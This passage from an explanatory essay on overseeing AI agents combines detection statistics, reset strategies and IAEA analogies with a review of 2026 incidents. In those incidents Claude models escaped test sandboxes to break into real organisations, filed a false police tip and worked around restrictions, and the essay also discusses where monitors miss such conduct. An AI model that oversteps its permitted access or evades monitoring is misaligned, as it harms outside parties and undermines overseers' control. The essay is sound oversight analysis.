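The warning has to leave enough time for a check. With h = 0.002, the probability takes about three weeks to rise from 4% to 8%. With h = 0.01 it takes about four days, so if a thorough check takes a week to arrange, the overseer needs a lower warning level or a faster check.

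An alarm can skip the warning stage. If a check detects a fault with probability 0.8 and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 16. If the probability of a fault was at the warning level of 4%, the alarm raises it to 40%, and the agent stops at once.

The overseer should save everything before trying to fix anything, because a restart could erase the evidence. Inspectors similarly "freeze" material under seal until they can measure it. Pausing the agent may leave some of its work running, such as a mail-forwarding rule, a scheduled job or a second agent it started. The overseer has to find and stop these separately.

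The reconstruction should use records that the agent couldn't have altered, such as those of the mail server, the billing system and the supplier. It helps to separate what these records confirm about the missing period from what the overseer infers from them and what remains unknown. If the mail server's records are complete but the billing system's are not, the practice can rule out a leak by email but still not know whether the agent changed any bills.

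The overseer still needs fresh verification after a good reconstruction, which may account for every message the agent sent and still miss a bad note in the agent's memory that will affect next week's work. After the alarm in the example, three independent clean checks are needed to bring the probability from 40% to 0.6%, and the checks must be able to find different faults. Fewer checks may be enough if the overseer finds an innocent cause for the alarm.

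The restart level is well below the stop level because an agent that restarted at 7.9% would have to stop again almost immediately.

### Who decides, and what a false alarm costs

Pausing the agent should be easier than restarting it. A mistaken pause costs this practice about $1,000 a day, so anyone on duty should be able to pause the agent, and the monitoring software should be able to do so without waiting for a person. A mistaken restart could cost far more, so the decision to restart should go to someone who has read the results of the new tests and isn't the person most inconvenienced by the pause.

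Both levels should be set before they are needed, because someone who chooses a threshold after seeing the alarm can always find one that keeps the agent running. The IAEA chooses the false-alarm probability for its statistical tests before running them, and generally sets it low, at about 1%, to limit how many false anomalies it has to investigate.

At the agency, inspectors establish the facts and a board of 35 countries decides how to respond. Separating the two roles is sensible, but an agent can do damage long before a board meets, so a practice manager can decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and leave the overseer to apply that limit. The supplier may be the only party able to test the model properly, but it has an interest in getting the agent back into service, so the overseer should ask for the test results as well as the supplier's conclusion.

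False alarms cost a single practice little. A check every 20 days with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about one a year, and a two-day pause costs $2,000. A supplier with 1,000 such customers would face two or three false alarms every day, each needing several more checks. The supplier would be under constant pressure to raise the threshold or to approve restarts without reading much. Even with this fairly good check, three in five alarms at the 4% level are false.

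Narrower permissions help here too. If a second check takes only a few hours, the supplier could block the riskiest actions as soon as the alarm sounds, and pause the agent only if the second check also raises an alarm or can't be finished that day. The agent could still do the practice some damage in those hours, but staff who lose two days to every false alarm will soon look for ways around the system.

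### Resetting the agent instead of looking

An overseer can also return an agent to a known condition without finding out whether anything was wrong. *FlipIt* (Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) studies this idea as a game between an attacker and a defender competing to control a resource, such as a computer or a password. Either can take control at any moment, but each move carries a fixed penalty. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by making a move. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average penalty for moving.

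One of their applications is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that its owner can throw away and rebuild from a clean copy. The overseer could treat the medical agent the same way, regularly restoring its memory and sessions to a version that has passed its tests.

Suppose the daily chance of losing control is 0.002, and the overseer resets the agent every 20 days. Suppose also that a reset always restores control. The probability that control is lost rises from zero to 3.9% just before the next reset, and averages about

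0.002 × 20 / 2 = 2%

Over a long deployment, control is therefore absent about 2% of the time. The probability that it is absent never reaches the 5% ceiling, even though the overseer hasn't checked anything. A reset is as good as a perfect check for the faults it clears, and it also removes faults that no available check could find.

The drawback is that the agent loses its useful notes as well. If a reset costs C, lost control does D of damage a day, and T is the number of days between resets, the average daily cost is about C/T + hDT/2. This is lowest at

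T = √(2C / hD)

If damage is $20,000 a day, as before, and each reset takes $400 of staff time, the best interval between resets is about four and a half days. If a reset costs only $100, the best interval is just over two days. Van Dijk and colleagues also recommend making resets cheap, because a defender who can afford to reset often enough may leave the attacker no reason to continue.

The best timing for resets depends on what the attacker can learn. If the attacker gets no feedback during the game, evenly spaced resets with a random start work better than resets at independent random intervals with the same average rate. But an attacker who finds out when the last reset happened can strike just after each evenly spaced reset and keep control most of the time. The defender then does better with random gaps in which the next reset is equally likely at any moment. The results for patrols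 that an agent can see are closely similar.

Resetting the agent at random times doesn't help if the attacker notices every reset and can return without effort. If a harmful instruction is in an old email, the agent may read it again an hour after the reset, so the overseer has to remove the email as well.

The overseer may also learn nothing from a reset. In the game, a move reveals who was in control, but as van Dijk and colleagues point out, someone who changes a password doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen the old one. Likewise, an overseer who wipes the agent's memory without examining it will never find out how often the agent goes wrong. Saving a copy of the memory before each reset and examining some of the copies later would show how often this happens and whether the assumed 0.002 is roughly right.

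The most serious limitation is that resetting an agent doesn't remove any bad disposition the model acquired in training. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a version of the game in which the defender can either patch a computer, which is easier, or reinstall all its software. Only reinstalling removes an attacker who got in through a previously unknown flaw. Clearing an agent's memory is like patching, because the disposition would be in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and every reset loads the same weights.

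If there is a 1% chance at the start that the model has such a disposition, the probability that something is wrong peaks at 4.9% before each reset instead of 3.9%, and falls only to 1% afterwards. Even hourly resets would not bring it below 1%. To lower it further, the overseer needs either evidence about the model or a replacement model, which may have faults of its own.

### Where uranium is a poor guide

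Because uranium doesn't multiply, inspectors can add what a plant had at the start of the year to what arrived, then subtract what left and what remains. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". If it is more than two or three times the standard error of the measurements, measurement error is an unlikely explanation. If Iran let the inspectors measure its whole stock tomorrow, they could learn a good deal about the past 17 months, although damage from the attacks might make it hard to account for all the material.

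Information has no such balance. An agent that copies the patient list leaves the original in place, so even the most thorough inspection of the practice's database can't show that nobody took a copy. Inspectors sometimes visit two plants at once so that a state can't move the same uranium between them and have it counted twice. An overseer faces a similar risk because the agent can also be copied, and an unaltered copy could take the tests while an altered one does the work. The record of which version is running should therefore come from the system that runs it.

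There is also much less time to respond. A state needs at least a week to make weapon parts from stolen metal, but an agent can act in seconds unless limits and holds slow it down.

In other ways, the overseer is better off than the inspectors. Unlike uranium, an agent can leave a detailed log of its actions, so the overseer can reconstruct a missing week if the log is kept where the agent can't change it. The overseer can also save the agent exactly as it was when an alarm went off, run a hundred copies on the request that triggered the alarm, and see how many do the same thing again.

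## Judging a real record: AI incidents of 2026

An overseer who keeps good logs can work out afterwards what an agent did. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to do this for several months of its agents' activity. It has since disclosed enough dates and counts for an outsider to judge how well it had been keeping track of that activity.

The incidents happened while Anthropic and its partners were testing models or using them internally, not in ordinary customer use. In the most serious cases, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released models have, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore no guide to how often a medical practice's agent would misbehave, but they show how long evidence of serious misbehaviour can sit unread in an overseer's own logs.

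### Four questions to ask about an incident

1. How long was it from the event to its discovery?
2. How long was it from the discovery until the overseer told the people affected?
3. What share of the agents' activity was the overseer observing?
4. What did the overseer still not know afterwards?

Slow discovery means the checks were too far apart or missed the fault. Slow notification usually has other causes, such as legal caution or doubt about whom to tell, so an overseer should record the two delays separately. A clean result is stronger evidence when a larger share of the agent's activity was observed. Whether the overseer's uncertainty is back below the ceiling depends on what is still unknown.

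Only incidents that someone has found have a known time to discovery, so the average makes oversight look faster than it is. The delay also affects how many undiscovered incidents there are at any given time. In the long run,

average number undiscovered = incidents per month × average months to discovery

If two incidents happen each month and each takes three months to find (assumed numbers), six are undiscovered on an average day, even though the overseer eventually finds every one.

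### Three intrusions found in a day, and a fourth in August

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment of an outside partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

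Anthropic found all three intrusions within a day of starting its search, and sent notices to the affected organisations three days later. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest intrusions dated from April and had gone undiscovered for between 85 and 114 days, nearly all of that time because nobody had run the search.

The search also missed an intrusion. In its fuller assessment of 9 September, Anthropic said it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real target in January. The intrusion had gone undiscovered for at least six months, much longer than any delay Anthropic knew of in July.

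The problem was the list of runs to search, so reading the listed transcripts more carefully wouldn't have helped. Anthropic needed to start from a separate record, as auditors do. It could have used the network logs, since they would show an internet connection whether or not the run was on the list. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

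Before the summer, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random sample of 299 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 1% chance of including any of the six bad ones. A 95% chance would have required sampling 39% of the runs.

Counting the January case, the seven bad runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have left plenty of time for live monitoring. Checking every run once every ten hours would have caught each bad run in progress at least once, though perhaps not before the harm began.

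### What a search of 481 million transcripts can rule out

After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and much of the material from training. It first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known intrusions again and no others of similar or worse severity.

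This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, and it required good records. People would have needed more than 750,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts at five minutes each, so using a model for the second stage was reasonable. But the strength of the result depends on the search's detection probability, which four known cases can't establish. A search that detects each intrusion with probability d finds all four with probability d⁴, which is 5% when d is 0.47. Finding all four is therefore compatible with a search that misses about half of all intrusions. The four cases were also very similar, since they all came from cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them before the search started.

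The first stage also consistently misses incidents that leave no sign of internet access, which might include an agent quietly damaging a file on an internal system.

The number of intrusions also depends on how often the models had an opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. In Anthropic's first search, the figure was six in 141,006. The two rates are compatible because the larger group includes every run that might have had access, even if the model never found the connection or had no reason to use it. A low overall incident rate may therefore mean that opportunities were rare, so an overseer should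 also calculate the rate among runs where the agent had one.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, so the website's own screening had prevented the harm long before Anthropic's oversight could.

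The 81 days include both the time to discover the tip and the time to notify the police, and the two dates don't show how long each took. If Anthropic found the tip in early October, its monitoring was slow. If it found the tip in August, its monitoring was faster, but the police waited weeks for no good reason. A customer can limit the notification delay, for example with a contract that requires the supplier to give notice within three days of discovery.

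Two days after the police learned of the tip, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes a wider group of cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and had worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers these cases much less severe than the intrusions, and says those identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

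The October cases don't contradict September's clean result, which covered only incidents at least as severe as the intrusions. They do show that such a result is little evidence about milder incidents. An overseer who reports finding nothing serious should state what counted as serious.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | What Anthropic was observing | Still unknown afterwards |
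|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions found in July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days for two organisations, longer for the third | Generally a sample, after the runs had finished | Whether the list of runs was complete |
| January intrusion found in August | 6 to 8 months | At most 39 days | The first search left these transcripts out | Why the model did it, which Anthropic had examined only briefly |
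| False police tip | 81 days for both delays together | Included in the 81 days | The police learned of it only from Anthropic | How many milder cases remained |

### What the models were aiming at

The transcripts quickly settled many questions about the models' state, but Anthropic's explanation of their intent changed. On 30 July it described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. On 9 September it said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed when the only evidence was what Claude had written. It now identified two forms of misalignment: a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight.

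*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic told Congress the misconfiguration was the best explanation and later retracted this. An overseer who must report quickly can avoid this problem by separating facts established by the logs from inferences about intent.

Anthropic changed its view partly because of an experiment that good logs make possible. It restarted the models from points within the recorded runs, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw, and observed what they did next. In the original run, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which Anthropic took in July as a reason for cautious optimism. In most of the reruns the model continued, so the original result may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.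 Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on real systems, but the test can't show this, because a test that a model can recognise is weak evidence about its intent. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training and didn't find a single one.

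### What Anthropic changed

The company's response resembled the graded steps described earlier. The company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. Before restarting, it added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring, which reviews transcripts after the event, to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

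Outside partners must now commit to verifying before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, telling the model what is out of bounds, and monitoring the run continuously. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. When Anthropic replayed the main incidents to its monitors, the new live monitors caught them reliably, but some of the other monitors would have missed one incident.

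The August post also describes an earlier problem with reviewers' capacity. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to make the final decision on each one the systems flagged. This is the situation in which a reviewer has too many agents to ever catch up. In response, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

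### A risk rating that rose with uncertainty

In mid-August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the chance of catastrophic harm from its most capable models as of 15 July. It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of increased uncertainty, and noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". An overseer trying to bound uncertainty should do the same, because a risk rating should rise when the overseer knows less, even if nothing bad has happened. But a single rating doesn't show whether it rose because harm became more likely or because the evaluator became less certain.

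According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed in the report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, and retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who relied on the earlier rating in the meantime was relying on a check that wasn't fully working. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also points to a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

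Much of the case for a low rating depends on not having seen evidence of serious misalignment. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out Anthropic's argument that this lack of evidence counts against such misalignment, because its models are unlikely to be able to plan and carry out misaligned actions without monitoring detecting some sign of it. Anthropic adds that a misaligned model trying to cause reversible harm within the company would probably make several attempts, many of them where monitoring was in place, and that Anthropic would probably detect at least one and then deal with the problem.

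This is an argument for one-time detection. Suppose each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being caught. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one detection is 89%, but on average four attempts succeed before the first detection. That may be acceptable if the company can undo the harm, and Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible harm. But the overseer remains uninformed until the first detection. The argument also depends on monitoring the places where attempts happen, and Anthropic admits that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

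The report was itself incomplete when it came out. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, though the institute had published its findings ten days earlier.

### METR's review

In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

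The doubt about methods matters more than the agreement on the rating. Suppose Anthropic's methods would rate the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is higher. A "low" rating would then reduce a 50% chance of higher risk only to 42%. Most of the reassurance has to come from other evidence, and for METR it came from what the models couldn't yet do.

Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* relied on a similar limit when it concluded that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust. But this reason applies only to the models assessed, and it weakens with each more capable model.

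The review was fairly lightweight, and METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The arrangement came before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, so later reviewers may be able to test the monitoring directly.

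### The comparison with OpenAI

In the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search, the models got out through a previously unknown flaw, while Claude used a connection that was already open. Checking the settings before each run would have found Anthropic's misconfiguration but could have missed OpenAI's flaw. An overseer therefore needs to observe the models' actions as well as the environment's settings.

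Anthropic stresses that it found its own intrusions by searching for them, before the affected organisations had noticed. This is to its credit, but it doesn't show that Anthropic found them early. To compare the two companies' delays, an outsider needs the dates of the event, the discovery and the first notice to the affected organisation. The date of OpenAI's public disclosure, 21 July, is none of these. Fortune reports that in September OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour.

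METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems doing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Publishing those three dates for every incident, along with the number of runs observed, would be an easy way to supply some of it.

### Did Anthropic keep its uncertainty within bounds?

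On a favourable reading, searching afterwards worked as one-time detection, though late, and found little. Anthropic went through hundreds of millions of transcripts, found seven runs with serious intrusions, told the affected organisations, and published findings that made the company look worse than its first account had.

The searches haven't provided the evidence needed to support the further claim that little remains undiscovered. If Anthropic planted 100 faults of several kinds among the transcripts and the search found 95, the probability of detecting faults of those kinds would be between 89% and 98%. Anthropic could also compare its list of transcripts with network logs or computing bills to check that no runs are missing.

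A second, independent search would help as well. Suppose one search finds 8 incidents, another finds 10, and 5 are on both lists (again, assumed numbers). The first search found half of what the second did, so it probably found about half of everything, which gives an estimated total of

8 × 10 / 5 = 16

The two lists contain 13 different incidents, so about three remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy cases, and it can't include anything neither search could detect. METR may be able to run a second search of this kind. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks.

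On a less favourable reading, the long delays show that uncertainty wasn't bounded. A delay alone doesn't prove this, because an overseer might have known that it wasn't looking, put the chance of an undiscovered intrusion at 20%, and decided to accept it. Proving it requires a dated record of what the overseer believed and what ceiling it had set. Anthropic's account supplies part of that record. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until July, and Anthropic had been relying largely on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. By 1 May at least two intrusions had happened without Anthropic knowing.

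*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) suggests why the rest of the proof is hard to find. Companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify, so Cotra worries that it is premature to talk about auditing them. She also thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months. A company could start with narrower claims, such as the longest time that any agent's activity goes unchecked.

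For evaluations up to late July, the less favourable reading is the better one. For months, Anthropic was wrong about whether its agents had access to the internet, a basic fact about their state. This conclusion doesn't automatically extend to its internal coding agents, which it was already monitoring offline, but METR's doubts about that monitoring are a reason for caution.

The changes made in August should shorten the delays, but only incidents that begin after them can show whether they do. The false tip happened in July, so it doesn't count. A few quick discoveries this autumn would be encouraging but weak evidence, because the incidents that are easiest to find come to light first. If an intrusion in September took as long to discover as the one in January, nobody would know about it until at least March 2027.
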